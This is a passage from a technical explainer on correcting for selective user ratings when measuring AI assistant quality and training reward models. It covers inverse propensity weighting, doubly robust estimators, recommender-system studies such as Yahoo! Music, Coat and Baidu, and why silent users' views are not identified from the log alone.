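The average prediction is 72.5%, and weighting alone gives 72%. The doubly robust estimate is 73.5%, closer to the true 75% than either. It is 1 point too low for coding and 2 points too low for chat, so the errors don't cancel.

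The correction can also make the prediction error bigger. This happens when the estimated propensity is less than half the true one, because the factor (1 − π/π̂) then exceeds 1 in absolute value. For example, if the analyst estimated the chat propensity at 0.1% instead of 1%, the doubly robust estimate for chat would be 180%.

When the predictions and propensities are both accurate, DR's main advantage over IPW is lower variance. IPW multiplies each full rating by a large weight, while DR multiplies only the difference between the rating and its prediction. With both correct, DR's standard deviation in the two-topic example is 2.5 points, compared with 7 for IPW and 2.8 for self-normalised IPW.

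Dudík and colleagues tested IPW and DR on nine public classification datasets. For each example, they picked one possible label at random and revealed only whether that label was right. They then used this data to estimate a classifier's error rate, and repeated the process 500 times. Both IPW and DR were unbiased, and DR had the lower variance. Averaging the predictions of a simple linear model gave a much larger bias. Dudík and colleagues knew every propensity exactly because they had chosen the labels at random themselves, whereas analysts of user feedback have to estimate propensities.

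### Learning the two parts together

To train a reward model with the doubly robust method, developers need to predict its loss on each unrated reply. A second model, the imputation model, supplies these predictions *êᵢ*, and the training loss becomes

(1/*n*) Σ [ *êᵢ* + *Rᵢ* (*eᵢ* − *êᵢ*) / π̂*ᵢ* ].

The reward model's losses change each time developers update it, so a fixed imputation model soon goes out of date. *Doubly Robust Joint Learning for Recommendation on Data Missing Not at Random* (2019) therefore trains the two models together. According to *StableDR* (Li, Zheng and Wu, 2022), this method estimates the propensities first, then alternates between updating the prediction model and updating the imputation model. Later refinements include *Enhanced Doubly Robust Learning for Debiasing Post-Click Conversion Rate Estimation* (2021), which modifies the estimator to reduce its variance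 further while keeping it doubly robust.

Very small propensities remain a problem because they can make the weighted correction arbitrarily large. To address this, Li and colleagues first predict the loss on every reply. They then learn the propensities under the constraint that the weighted average of the predicted losses over the rated replies equals their plain average over all replies. The final estimate is the self-normalised average of the observed losses.

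The two-topic example shows why this is still doubly robust. Using satisfaction instead of loss for simplicity, suppose the predictions are correct at 60% for coding and 90% for chat, so the average prediction over all replies is 75%. The weighted average prediction over the rated replies can equal 75% only if coding and chat ratings each get half of the total weight. The constraint therefore ensures the right weights even if the analyst's propensity model would have produced wrong ones. If the propensity model is right, its weights already satisfy the constraint in a large log, so the constraint changes nothing. Because each normalised weight lies between 0 and 1, the estimate stays within the range of the observed values.

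Kweon (2024), in *Doubly Calibrated Estimator for Recommendation on Data Missing Not At Random*, blames many failures of doubly robust methods on poor calibration and proposes recalibrating both the propensity model and the imputation model. A propensity model is well calibrated if, for example, users rate about 1% of the replies to which it assigns a 1% chance of a rating. Developers can check this easily because the log shows whether users rated each reply. They can check the imputation model's predictions only on replies that users rated. Li and colleagues point to the same weakness in the imputation model, which learns from rated replies and has to extrapolate to unrated ones.

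### Estimating how a different assistant would do

So far, the aim has been to measure the quality of the replies that the assistant gave. To estimate how a different assistant would have done, an analyst also has to correct for the logging propensity. Researchers call this off-policy evaluation, where a policy is a rule for choosing what to show. The weight for each rated reply becomes

(new probability of the reply / logging propensity) × (1 / feedback propensity).

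In the earlier example, an assistant answers a tax question briefly 90% of the time and at length 10% of the time. Suppose short answers satisfy 70% of users and long ones 90%, and that users rate 4% of short answers and 2% of long ones, whether or not they are satisfied. Developers want to estimate the share of users a new version would satisfy if it gave the long answer half the time. The true share is 80%.

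| | Replies | Thumbs up | Thumbs down | Weight | Weighted thumbs up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 9,000 | 252 | 108 | 13.9 | 3,500 |
| Long | 1,000 | 18 | 2 | 250 | 4,500 |
| All | 10,000 | 270 | 110 | | 8,000 |

Each long answer gets a weight of (0.5 / 0.1) × (1 / 0.02) = 250, and the weighted total gives the correct 80%. Correcting only for who rates gives 72%, which is the quality of the old assistant. Correcting only for which answers the old assistant preferred gives 77%, even with self-normalised weights. But the double correction reduces the effective sample size from 380 ratings to 76.

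*Off-Policy Evaluation for Recommendations with Missing-Not-At-Random Rewards* (Takahashi, Maru and Shoji, 2025) studies this product of two probabilities for ranked lists, where users are less likely to notice items further down. In the paper's simulation, an estimator that used the true observation probabilities was unbiased but had high variance. A cruder version, which used the average observation rate at each position, had the lowest overall error. When position mattered most, the cruder version's mean squared error was about 88% lower than that of an estimator that corrected only for the logging propensity.

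Takahashi and colleagues keep the logging weights manageable by using the probability of showing an item's category instead of the item itself. This is valid only if the category captures everything about the item that affects the reward, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption. In the tax example, "short" and "long" are categories of this kind. Without such categories, the weights for a language model's replies quickly become extreme, because small differences in probability multiply over the length of a reply. If a new model gives each of 500 tokens (words or word fragments) a probability only 1% higher than the old model did, the reply's weight is 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145.

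Developers face a further problem if they train an assistant by searching for the policy with the highest estimated score. Unlike the weights in a reward model's loss, these weights change with each candidate policy, so the search can exploit them. Suppose developers code thumbs up as 0 and thumbs down as −1. An assistant that never produces any reply in the log has a weight of zero on every rating, so its estimated score is 0, the best possible, however bad its replies are. Swaminathan and Joachims call this *propensity overfitting*. If developers instead code thumbs up as 1 and thumbs down as 0, an assistant can get an estimated score far above 1 by concentrating on a few logged replies that were unlikely under the old system. In both cases, the average weight is far from its expected value of 1, which developers can use as a warning sign. Self-normalisation divides the estimate by that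 average, which largely removes the incentive to exploit the weights.

### When satisfaction affects who rates

In the running example, the log contains nothing that explains why dissatisfied users rate more often, so a propensity model trained on it can only estimate the overall rating rate, 180 out of 10,000, or 1.8%. Every rating then gets the same weight of about 56. The 80 thumbs up count as 4,444 satisfied users, and the estimated satisfaction rate is 44%, the same as the raw average.

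The Horvitz–Thompson proof still holds, but it requires the probability that this user rates this reply, which here depends on whether the user is satisfied. With the true rates of 1% and 5%, each thumbs up has a weight of 100 and each thumbs down a weight of 20. The 80 thumbs up represent 8,000 satisfied users and the 100 thumbs down represent 2,000 dissatisfied ones, which gives the true satisfaction rate of 80%. A reward model trained with these weights would also recover the log 5 missing from its scores.

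The log alone does not reveal those rates, as a later section explains, but a small random sample of ratings can supply them. Schnabel and colleagues use Bayes' rule:

P(*R* = 1 | *Y*) = P(*Y* | *R* = 1) × P(*R* = 1) / P(*Y*).

For thumbs up in the running example, this is 0.444 × 0.018 / 0.8 = 0.01. The first two quantities come from the log. But P(*Y*) is the true share of satisfied users, which is what the analyst wanted to estimate, so the formula doesn't help estimate the average. The formula is more useful for training a reward model, because a modest random sample can supply weights for many volunteered ratings. Even then, one pair of rates for the whole product would miss any differences in κ between kinds of reply.

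Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data*, measured how much the right propensities improve estimates. They simulated people going through a series of decisions, with higher rewards making people more likely to drop out of the data. An estimator that used only the observed cases was about 0.6 too low. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 90% of the time with 500 people but only 82% with 1,000, because the larger sample narrowed the intervals without removing the bias. Weights based on reward-dependent dropout rates almost eliminated the bias and raised coverage to 94%. The researchers estimated those rates with a *shadow variable* that they had built into the simulation. Such a variable is related to the reward but, given the reward, unrelated to dropout.

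*Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (Wei, Qu and Miao, 2026) also uses a shadow variable, the situation that follows each decision, to fill in the missing rewards directly. This avoids dividing by small propensities. Most of the recommender methods above are more limited than their titles suggest. Li and colleagues and Takahashi and colleagues describe their data as missing not at random, but their propensities depend only on recorded facts such as user features or position, so in the terms used here they correct for ratings that are missing at random.

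Doubly robust estimation does not help in the running example, because its prediction model and its weighted correction both rely on the same raters. A model trained on the 180 ratings predicts 44% for every reply. These predictions match the ratings on average, so the weighted correction averages zero and the estimate stays at 44%.

The formula for the bias shows what goes wrong. Let *r* be the share of thumbs up among raters for a given *X*. If ratings are missing at random, *r* equals *q*. Otherwise, the error for that kind of reply is

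(*m̂* − *r*) × (1 − π/π̂) + (*r* − *q*),

where π is the overall share of such replies that users rate. Better predictions of the observed ratings and better propensity estimates shrink the product, but they leave the gap between raters and everyone else, *r* − *q*, untouched. In the running example, that gap is −36 points. Even a correct prediction doesn't survive. If an analyst somehow knew that satisfaction was 80% and used that as the prediction, the ratings would appear to show that it was 36 points too high, and the correction would pull the estimate back down to 44%.

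The usual diagnostics would show no problem. The weights are equal, so the effective sample size is the full 180. The estimated propensity of 1.8% matches the share of replies that users rated, and the prediction of 44% would match any ratings the analyst had set aside for testing.

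## What has recommender-system research shown about missing ratings and their correction?

Researchers cannot tell from volunteered ratings alone whether they fairly represent the ratings that everyone would have given. They also need ratings of items that users did not pick for themselves. Recommender-system researchers have had such data since 2006, and it showed that the volunteered ratings were badly unrepresentative. Corrections have made predicted ratings far more accurate when researchers had some ratings of randomly chosen items, but they have improved the ranking of items much less.

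### The Yahoo! Music study

Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2007), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, studied LaunchCast, Yahoo!'s internet radio service. Listeners could rate the current song from one to five stars, and their ratings influenced what the service played them. Over three weeks in August and September 2006, 35,786 listeners followed a link in the player to the study's website. They answered a questionnaire and then rated ten songs drawn at random from a list of 1,000, with a 30-second clip of each. The researchers compared these ratings with those the same people had already given to songs on the list during normal listening. Most of the analysis covers the 5,400 participants with at least ten such earlier ratings.

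Ratings of four and five stars were far more common for songs people had chosen to rate than for songs drawn at random. In about 1,700 cases, the same person had rated the same song both by choice and as part of the random draw. The two ratings agreed well, so changes of mind alone don't explain the difference.

The questionnaire asked how often people rate songs they hate, dislike, feel neutral about, like or love. The researchers also used data from 400 participants to estimate how likely listeners were to have volunteered a rating for a song, given how many stars they would give it. The table matches the five opinions to the five star levels.

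| Listener's opinion | Listeners who say they rate such songs "very often" | Chance that such a song has a rating |
|---|---|---|
| Hate (1 star) | 78% | 1.4% |
| Don't like (2) | 64% | 1.1% |
| Neutral (3) | 37% | 2.7% |
| Like (4) | 73% | 6.3% |
| Love (5) | 94% | 22.5% |

In the LaunchCast data, a song that a listener would give five stars was 16 times as likely to have a rating as one they would give a single star. In the running example, by contrast, dissatisfied users are more likely to rate. If satisfied users there were instead 16 times as likely to rate as dissatisfied ones, over 98% of the ratings would be thumbs up, although only 80% of users were satisfied.

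The two columns differ on songs that people hate, probably because the last column reflects two kinds of selection. A song gets a rating only if the listener hears it and then chooses to rate it, and LaunchCast seldom plays songs that a listener's earlier ratings suggest they would hate. An assistant's log contains only replies that the user received, so the middle column is a better guide to what happens there. That column, which is based on listeners' own reports, suggests that people rate songs most often when they feel strongly about them, whether they like or dislike them. When asked directly, 65% of listeners said that their opinion of a song affects whether they rate it.

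Marlin and colleagues caution that the difference between the two sets of ratings does not prove that the data are MNAR. A listener's other ratings might predict both their taste and which songs they rate, and then a rich enough model could treat the unrated songs as missing at random. They still consider the difference compelling evidence when combined with the questionnaire. The listeners also volunteered, so they were not a random sample, although the songs were.

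### Modelling who rates

The same team tested whether modeling missingness improves predictions. Their basic model sorts listeners into groups with similar tastes and estimates, for each group and song, the probability of each star rating. It ignores unrated songs. The extended model adds five probabilities, one for each star level, that a listener will rate a song they would give that many stars. Since listeners rate few of the songs they dislike, a missing rating is weak evidence of dislike in this model.

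The researchers trained both models on about 218,000 volunteered ratings and tested them on 50,000 random ones. The basic model's predictions were off by 1.21 stars on average, compared with 0.71 for the extended model with the five numbers fixed at the values in the table's last column. Adding more groups to the basic model made it fit the volunteered ratings better and predict the random ones slightly worse.

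This success depended on the 4,000 random ratings behind those five numbers. When the researchers let the model adjust the numbers to fit the volunteered ratings, it still beat the basic model but came nowhere near 0.71, even with the right values as a strong starting assumption. The adjusted model tended to treat nearly every missing rating as two stars.

Benjamin Marlin and Richard Zemel continued this work in 2009 with a paper on ranking as well as prediction. In 2010 and 2011, as Schnabel and colleagues describe it, Harald Steck instead looked for performance measures that selective ratings distort less, such as recall, the share of the items a user likes that the system recommends. Suppose a listener likes 50 songs and has rated ten of them. If the listener is equally likely to rate any song they like, those ten are a fair sample of the 50, so the share of them that a recommender places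 near the top of its list estimates the share for all 50, no matter how many disliked songs are unrated. The assumption fails if listeners mostly rate hits, so Steck's 2011 version used an item's popularity as a stand-in for its propensity.

### Recommendation as a treatment

In 2016, Schnabel and colleagues proposed treating recommendation like medicine, with showing a user a film corresponding to giving a patient a drug, and the rating to the outcome. In a clinical trial, the researchers decide who gets the drug and know the probability that each patient receives it. Likewise, the probabilities are known when an advertising system chooses which advertisement to show. Film viewers choose for themselves, as patients do outside a trial, so the analyst has to estimate these probabilities, called propensities.

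Earlier methods modeled what people like and what they rate together. Marlin and Zemel, for example, fitted one large model of both. Inverse propensity weighting separates the two tasks, so an analyst can estimate the propensities first and then use the weights with almost any model of ratings.

To test the weights on data where the full set of ratings was known, the team took 100,000 film ratings from the MovieLens website, filled in the missing ones with a prediction model, and adjusted the results to a realistic spread of stars. They then hid 95% of the ratings. Four-star and five-star ratings were equally likely to stay visible, and each star below four cut that chance to a quarter, so a one-star rating was 1/64 as likely to stay visible as a five-star one.

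The team used the visible ratings to score several deliberately flawed sets of predictions. One set wrongly gave five stars to some one-star films, and another gave five stars to the same number of four-star films. The true average error was 0.102 stars for the first set and 0.026 for the second. Averaging over only the visible ratings reversed the ranking, giving 0.011 for the first and 0.173 for the second, because most of the one-star ratings were hidden. Weighting with the known propensities recovered both true values to three decimal places. The team also estimated the propensities from random samples of various sizes, and the weighted scores were never less accurate than the unweighted ones.

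The team then used two datasets of real ratings. The public version of the Yahoo data has over 300,000 volunteered ratings from 15,400 listeners and 54,000 ratings of randomly chosen songs from 5,400 of them. For the second dataset, called Coat, the team asked 290 online workers to browse a shop with 300 coats and find the one they most wanted to buy. Each worker then rated 24 coats they had looked at and 16 drawn at random. The team trained a matrix factorisation model, which describes each user and item by a short list of numbers and combines the two lists to predict a rating. The table gives the model's mean squared error on the ratings of randomly chosen items.

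| | Yahoo | Coat |
|---|---|---|
| Without weights | 1.891 | 1.202 |
| With weights | 0.989 | 1.093 |
| Source of the propensities | Random ratings | Recorded features |

Weighting cut the error by 48% on Yahoo and 9% on Coat. For Yahoo, the team set aside 5% of the random ratings, about 2,700, and used Bayes' rule to estimate how often listeners rate the songs they would give one star, two stars and so on. For Coat, the team used no random ratings, and instead used facts such as the shopper's age group and the coat's colour to predict which coats each shopper would rate.

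The lowest earlier error on Yahoo was 1.115, from Marlin and Zemel's model. José Miguel Hernández-Lobato, Neil Houlsby and Zoubin Ghahramani published a more elaborate joint model in 2014, but its error on Yahoo was no lower with its missingness component (2.175) than without it (2.166).

### Where the Yahoo improvement came from

The larger gain came on the dataset where the team had random ratings to estimate propensities. Such ratings also made a large difference in *Asymmetric Tri-training for Debiasing Missing-Not-At-Random Explicit Feedback* (Saito, 2020), which trained the same kind of model on Yahoo data with several sets of propensities. The error was 1.907 without weights. Propensities based on how many songs each listener had rated lowered it to 1.712, while those based on each song's popularity raised it to 1.940. Propensities that used random ratings lowered it to 1.055, but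 Saito notes that most real systems have no such ratings.

On Coat, the benefit of weighting almost disappeared. Saito's model had an error of 1.109 without weights and 1.105 with the best ones. The volunteered and random ratings have more similar distributions in this dataset, so there was less selection bias to correct.

Even the random ratings did not help Saito's model rank songs. A standard measure, nDCG@3, scores from 0 to 1 how well the top three recommendations match what the user likes best. On Yahoo, the model scored 0.351 both without weights and with the weights that nearly halved the error.

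These two results are consistent because the Yahoo weights depend only on the number of stars. They are the same for every song and listener, like a single value of κ in the running example. Training with these weights lowers almost all of the model's predictions, which makes them more accurate because people would give most unrated songs few stars, but it does little to change how the model ranks the songs. Changing the ranking would require propensities that capture how rating habits differ between songs, and estimating those takes much more data than estimating five numbers.

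A later experiment on Coat also found that weights helped more with measurement than with training. In *Towards Robust Offline Evaluation*, Khatami, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained models with and without weights to predict which coats a shopper would rate at least four stars. They measured ranking by AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen liked item above a randomly chosen disliked one. On ratings of randomly chosen coats, the AUC was 0.791 without weights and 0.789 with them.

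They also measured how well volunteered ratings could replace random ones for testing the unweighted model. On random ratings, shoppers liked 66% of the coats the model picked, and it found 22% of all the coats they liked. The estimates from volunteered ratings were far off, at 45% and 70%, but inverse propensity weighting changed them to 66% and 20%. The AUC improved less, from 0.751 to 0.760.

### Later refinements on the same test sets

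Researchers have since published dozens of improved estimators and tested many of them on Yahoo and Coat. *Unified Minimax Optimization Framework for Propensity Score Estimation in Debiased Recommendation* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a new method and compares it with more than 20 of them. The table shows the AUC of some of these methods on random ratings, where three or more stars count as a like.

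| Method | Yahoo | Coat |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.673 | 0.703 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.678 | 0.717 |
| Doubly robust joint learning (2019) | 0.685 | 0.723 |
| StableDR | 0.688 | 0.735 |
| Doubly calibrated estimator | 0.698 | 0.736 |
| Zheng and colleagues' method | 0.717 | 0.749 |

Ten years of work on these estimators has added between four and five percentage points of AUC on each dataset. On Yahoo, basic weighting adds half a point, far less than its effect on squared error would suggest. Zheng and colleagues stress that every correction they compared beats no correction, which they take as proof that selective ratings need attention.

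The consistency is encouraging, but the comparison has weaknesses. Coat has only 4,640 random ratings from 290 people, and results there vary by about half a point between training runs, so small differences in rank mean little. When many teams tune methods against the same two test sets, some of the progress may also be specific to those sets. The choice of model can matter as much as the correction. Khatami and colleagues trained an uncorrected model on Coat that reached an AUC of 0.791, higher than any in the table, but they set the threshold for a like at four stars, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

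Much of the recent work concerns what makes a propensity model good. A developer would normally train one to predict as accurately as possible who rates what. In *Propensity Matters*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2023) question whether this is the right goal and propose versions of the estimators that aim for balanced weights. Weights are balanced if the rated items, once weighted, have the same average features as all items. For example, if a tenth of all songs are jazz, jazz should make up a tenth of the weighted ratings.

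Zheng and colleagues try to achieve balance, calibration, low bias and low variance together. They sort all user–item pairs into bins by estimated propensity. In each bin, a second neural network searches for the weighting of pairs that produces the largest gap between the number of ratings users gave and the number the propensity model predicted. The propensity model then learns to close that gap. But like StableDR, their method uses propensities that depend only on recorded features, so it corrects only for ratings that are missing at random.

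### Hidden causes and unreliable ratings

Some researchers try to infer causes of rating that the log doesn't record. *The Deconfounded Recommender* (2018) infers them from what each user has consumed. If someone watches only Korean dramas, a model can infer a hidden taste that affects both what they watch and how they rate it, and then account for it. This requires neither random ratings nor extra facts about users. Alexander D'Amour published examples in which this kind of data cannot determine the causal effects. The paper argues that his examples rest on different assumptions from its own, so a company has to decide which assumptions fit its users.

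*Debiasing Recommendation by Learning Identifiable Latent Confounders* (2023) uses an additional recorded variable as a proxy for an unrecorded one. For example, a shopper's wealth may affect both what they see and what they like. The log does not record wealth, but the prices of recent purchases give a clue to it. The paper proves that such a proxy can make up for the missing variable under certain conditions. Other methods come with weaker claims. *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* (2025) describes one that assumes only that the true propensity lies within some range of the estimate, and trains the model for the worst case in that range. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) uses a small set of random ratings instead.

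Observed ratings can also be wrong. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Debiased Recommendation with Noisy Feedback*, consider users who follow public opinion or fill in forms carelessly. They assume that at least one user–item pair is certain to be a true like and at least one is certain to be a true dislike. Suppose the predicted chance of a positive rating runs from 5% to 90% across all pairs. The pair at 5% must then be the certain dislike, so 5% of dislikes are recorded as positive ratings. Likewise, 10% of likes are recorded as negative ones. A pair with a 60% chance of a positive rating has a (0.60 − 0.05) / 0.85, or 65%, chance of being a true like. These error rates depend entirely on the two most extreme predictions, which are often among the least reliable, so a modest mistake in either would affect every correction.

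### Position bias in search

Search engines face a related problem with clicks. A user who doesn't click on a result may have found it irrelevant or may never have looked that far down the page. Work on *unbiased learning to rank* often starts from the position-based model:

P(click) = P(user looks at that position) × P(result is relevant).

If users look at the fifth result one-fifth as often as the first, each click on the fifth should count five times as much as a click on the first. This is inverse propensity weighting, with the chance of looking as the propensity. A search engine is better placed to make this correction than a company is to correct its users' ratings, because the search engine records the position of every result and can change those positions.

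Results have to change position for this to work. Suppose page A always appears first and gets a click in 30% of searches, while page B always appears second and gets a click in 15%. Page B may be half as relevant, or users may look at the second position half as often. The log fits both explanations equally well. If the engine sometimes swaps the pages, and A gets clicks in only 15% of searches when it is second, position accounts for the whole difference. Engineers often find such swaps in logs from periods when they were testing two ranking systems side by side.

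Many companies use two-tower models, in which one part estimates relevance and another estimates the effect of position. Earlier studies found that these models rank worse when the search engine that collected their training clicks was better at putting relevant results first. One explanation is that position and relevance become hard to tell apart, but *Unidentified and Confounded?* (2025) argues that this is unsatisfying in theory because the model takes both into account. The earlier experiments used search engines that never swapped the positions of results, so the clicks may not have been enough to determine the model. The paper examines whether this alone could make performance decline gradually as the search engine improves.

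### The Baidu reproduction

Most tests of these corrections have used simulated clicks. In 2022, researchers working with the Chinese search engine Baidu released logs of 1.2 billion real search sessions, along with experts' relevance grades for the results of about 7,000 queries. In their experiments, four well-known corrections did no better overall than training on raw clicks.

Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, suspected a problem with those experiments because a random ordering of the results scored higher than any trained model. They removed placeholder pages that made up about a fifth of the data, trained a new language model to represent queries and results, and tuned every method separately. Their main measure, DCG@10, adds up the experts' grades for the top ten results, with less weight for lower positions. The table groups the methods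 by training loss. A pointwise loss is computed for each result separately, a listwise loss compares all the results on a page, and LambdaRank gives the most weight to pairs whose order most affects the ranking measure.

| Training loss | No correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 7.55 | 7.44 (inverse propensity weighting), 7.64 (two-tower), 7.66 (RegressionEM) |
| Listwise | 7.84 | 7.89 (inverse propensity weighting), 7.89 (dual learning) |
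| LambdaRank | 8.23 | 8.22 (pairwise debiasing) |

No correction raised the score by more than about 0.1, while moving from a pointwise loss to LambdaRank raised it by 0.7. BM25, an old formula that matches keywords and uses no clicks, scored 9.54. The corrections had larger effects, both good and bad, when the team trained whole language models on the clicks. The two-tower correction raised the pointwise score from 7.25 to 7.46, and inverse propensity weighting lowered it to 6.30. The best of these models used a listwise loss without any correction and scored 8.48.

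The corrections failed even though position did bias the clicks. Four ways of estimating how often users look at each position gave similar answers, and all showed attention falling steeply down the page. This agreement also makes it unlikely that the corrections failed because of a lack of swaps. The corrected pointwise models predicted clicks better than the uncorrected ones, so they had apparently learned the effect of position, but that did not help them put the results that experts preferred at the top.

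Hager and colleagues offer several explanations that don't imply the methods are flawed. The models learned from the top ten results of each search, but the experts also graded results from much further down. Only 13% of the graded queries appeared in the training data. Baidu's existing ranking may have been so good that clicks could add little. User biases may also depend on more than position. One team in a competition on the same data reported better rankings after accounting for features such as the height and media type of each result. Hager and colleagues stress that their findings apply only to this dataset.

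They also raise the possibility that users and experts want different things. A person searching for a film title may click on a streaming site, while an expert grades an encyclopedia article higher. A perfect correction for position would show what users would click on if they looked at every result, but a model trained on those corrected clicks could still score poorly on the experts' grades. If this happened, the Baidu results provide little evidence about whether the corrections recovered users' preferences. Testing that would require clicks on randomly ordered results.

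## Why can the log alone not reveal what silent users thought?

The log shows how often users press thumbs up and thumbs down. Very different combinations of reply quality and rating habits can produce the same two figures. Statisticians say that reply quality is not *identified*, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would not determine it without a further assumption.

### Two numbers, three unknowns

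In the running example, 0.8% of replies get a thumbs up and 1.0% get a thumbs down. Those figures depend on three unknowns: the share *q* of replies that are satisfactory, the probability *a* that a satisfied user leaves feedback, and the probability *b* that a dissatisfied user does.

thumbs up per reply = *q* × *a*

thumbs down per reply = (1 − *q*) × *b*

Morandi and Viswanathan describe this as "two equations in three unknowns". An analyst can choose almost any value of *q* and find rates that fit. For example, if *q* is 50%, *a* must be 1.6% and *b* 2%. The table shows three more combinations that fit.

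| Satisfactory replies | Satisfied users who rate | Dissatisfied users who rate | Thumbs up per reply | Thumbs down per reply | Silent users who are satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 5% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 81% |
| 44% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 44% |
| 20% | 4% | 1.25% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 20% |

In the 80% world, annoyed users complain and contented ones say nothing. In the 20% world, contented users show their appreciation and most of the disappointed ones leave. In all three worlds, a reply has a 0.8% chance of a thumbs up, a 1.0% chance of a thumbs down and a 98.2% chance of silence. Any log is therefore equally probable in all three, and no statistical method can use it to choose between them. With a thousand times more traffic, we could measure the 0.8% and the 1.0% more precisely, but the three worlds would still fit the data equally well.

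Copying gives even less information, because the log contains only the copy rate. If users copy 8% of some kind of reply, they might like 80% of those replies and copy a tenth of the ones they like, or like 20% and copy two-fifths of the ones they like. Wang and colleagues, who train a reward model on copies, prove that their training objective is unbiased if the model's estimates of who liked a reply and who was inclined to copy it are already correct. But the log does not determine those estimates. The objective treats them symmetrically, so they would fit the copies just as well if they were swapped.

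### A counterpart with equal fit

Ratings are missing at random (MAR) in the 44% world and missing not at random (MNAR) in the other two. Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) proved a general version of this result in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*. For any MNAR model fitted to incomplete data, some MAR model fits the observed data exactly as well.

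The proof is short when only one rating can be missing. For replies with recorded facts *X*, a complete model has three parts:

- how often users rate, P(*R* = 1 | *X*)
- what raters think, P(*Y* | *R* = 1, *X*)
- what silent users think, P(*Y* | *R* = 0, *X*)

The log contains evidence only about how often users rate and what raters think. Any MNAR model can therefore be converted into a MAR model that fits the log equally well. The conversion keeps those two parts of the model and assumes that silent users are exactly as satisfied as raters with the same recorded facts, which changes nothing observable. It turns both the 80% world and the 20% world into the 44% world.

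Molenberghs and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a survey of 2,074 Slovenians, taken a month before the country voted on independence in 1990. The survey asked whether people favoured independence and whether they would vote, and a quarter answered "don't know" to at least one question. Four MNAR models fitted the answers equally well, but their estimates of the share who would turn out and vote yes were 74%, 76%, 82% and 87%. All four had the same MAR counterpart, which gave 89.2%. The actual result was 88.5%.

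The researchers take this as support for using MAR models in the main analysis. That may be reasonable for surveys like this one, but only the vote itself showed which estimate was close. Choosing a model by fit would also have been misleading here. The model that assumed answers were missing completely at random had the worst fit of the nine they tried, yet its estimate of 89.2% was closer to the result than those of the four best-fitting models.

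No test on a log can therefore establish that ratings are MAR. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (Mohan and Pearl, 2018) shows that a test can sometimes refute MAR, but only if at least two variables have missing values. Suppose a product has thumbs buttons and also invites users to give stars at the end of a conversation. If both kinds of rating are MAR, then among users with the same recorded facts who pressed a thumb, those who pressed thumbs down should be just as likely to give stars as those who pressed thumbs up. A difference would refute MAR, but finding none would not establish it, because the test leaves out everyone who never pressed a thumb.

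### Why accurate predictions don't settle it

Developers usually judge a reward model by how well it predicts ratings held out of training. These ratings also come only from people who chose to rate, so a model that predicts 44% for every reply looks well calibrated in all three worlds. Even if the true figure is 80%, a model that correctly predicts 80% has an average cross-entropy loss of 0.99 on the held-out ratings, worse than the 0.69 from guessing 50% every time.

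Cross-validation, which repeats this kind of check on different parts of the data, has the same limitation. Morandi and Viswanathan tested it on about 10,000 replies from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 had scored every reply. They counted high scores as satisfactory, which gave a true quality of 62%, and simulated users who rated honestly but selectively. Within a topic, dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely as satisfied users to leave a rating. The table compares four models they fitted to the simulated ratings. Higher cross-validation scores are better.

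| Assumption about rating rates | Cross-validation score | Estimated quality |
|---|---|---|
| Depend on topic only | −134.7 | 36% |
| Depend on topic and satisfaction | −135.1 | 30% |
| Same, with prior knowledge of typical rates | −133.6 | 55% |
| Depend on satisfaction only | −220.9 | 85% |

Cross-validation clearly rejects the last model. The other three have nearly the same score, although their estimates range from 30% to 55%. Morandi and Viswanathan recommend testing such models on simulated data where the true quality is known, rather than choosing between them mainly by predictive score. The simulation is built on assumptions about how users decide to rate, so success there doesn't show that a model is right about real users.

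Verbeke, Molenberghs and Beunckens (2008), in *Formal and Informal Model Selection with Incomplete Data*, recommend checking separately how well a model fits the observed data and how much its conclusions change under different assumptions about the missing data. A good fit to the observed data does not show how sensitive the conclusions are to those assumptions.

### More facts and larger models

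Recording more facts divides the replies into more kinds, but the log still supplies only two numbers for each kind, and each kind has three unknowns. With 1,000 kinds, the log supplies 2,000 numbers for 3,000 unknowns. A larger language model can learn finer distinctions and estimate the two numbers for each kind more accurately, but it cannot supply a third number.

An analyst can estimate what silent users thought by adding an assumption that links different kinds of reply. Suppose an assistant satisfies 60% of coding users and 90% of travel users, and in both topics 1% of satisfied users and 5% of dissatisfied users leave a rating. If the analyst assumes that these two rating rates are the same in both topics, there are four unknowns, which are the two rating rates and the share of satisfied users in each topic. The analyst can solve for them using four numbers from the log, which are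 the shares of users in each topic who rate positively and negatively.

| | Thumbs up per reply | Thumbs down per reply | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.6% | 2.0% | 0.6%/*a* + 2.0%/*b* = 1 |
| Travel | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.9%/*a* + 0.5%/*b* = 1 |

In each equation, satisfied and dissatisfied users add up to all users. Solving the equations gives the correct rates of 1% and 5%, and so the correct quality for each topic. The topic acts as a shadow variable here because the analyst assumes it is related to rating only through satisfaction.

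The answer is reliable only if the assumption holds. If dissatisfied travel users actually rate 10% of the time, travel replies get a thumbs down 1.0% of the time, and the same calculation gives a quality of 50% for coding and 75% for travel. The equations still fit perfectly, so the analyst can't tell from the fit that the assumption is wrong. With more topics, the data can contradict the assumption, as happened with the last model in Morandi and Viswanathan's experiment. But even if shared rates fitted a hundred topics, an MAR model would fit them equally well.

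### Does enough text make ratings missing at random?

Chat logs contain far more detail than film-rating databases. The text of a conversation could account for everything that matters if it fully determines whether the user is satisfied, because the feedback propensity then can't depend on satisfaction separately from the text. Wang and colleagues note this special case in their work on people dropping out of a series of decisions. The text could also be enough if it captures whatever makes dissatisfied users rate more often, such as being a programmer.

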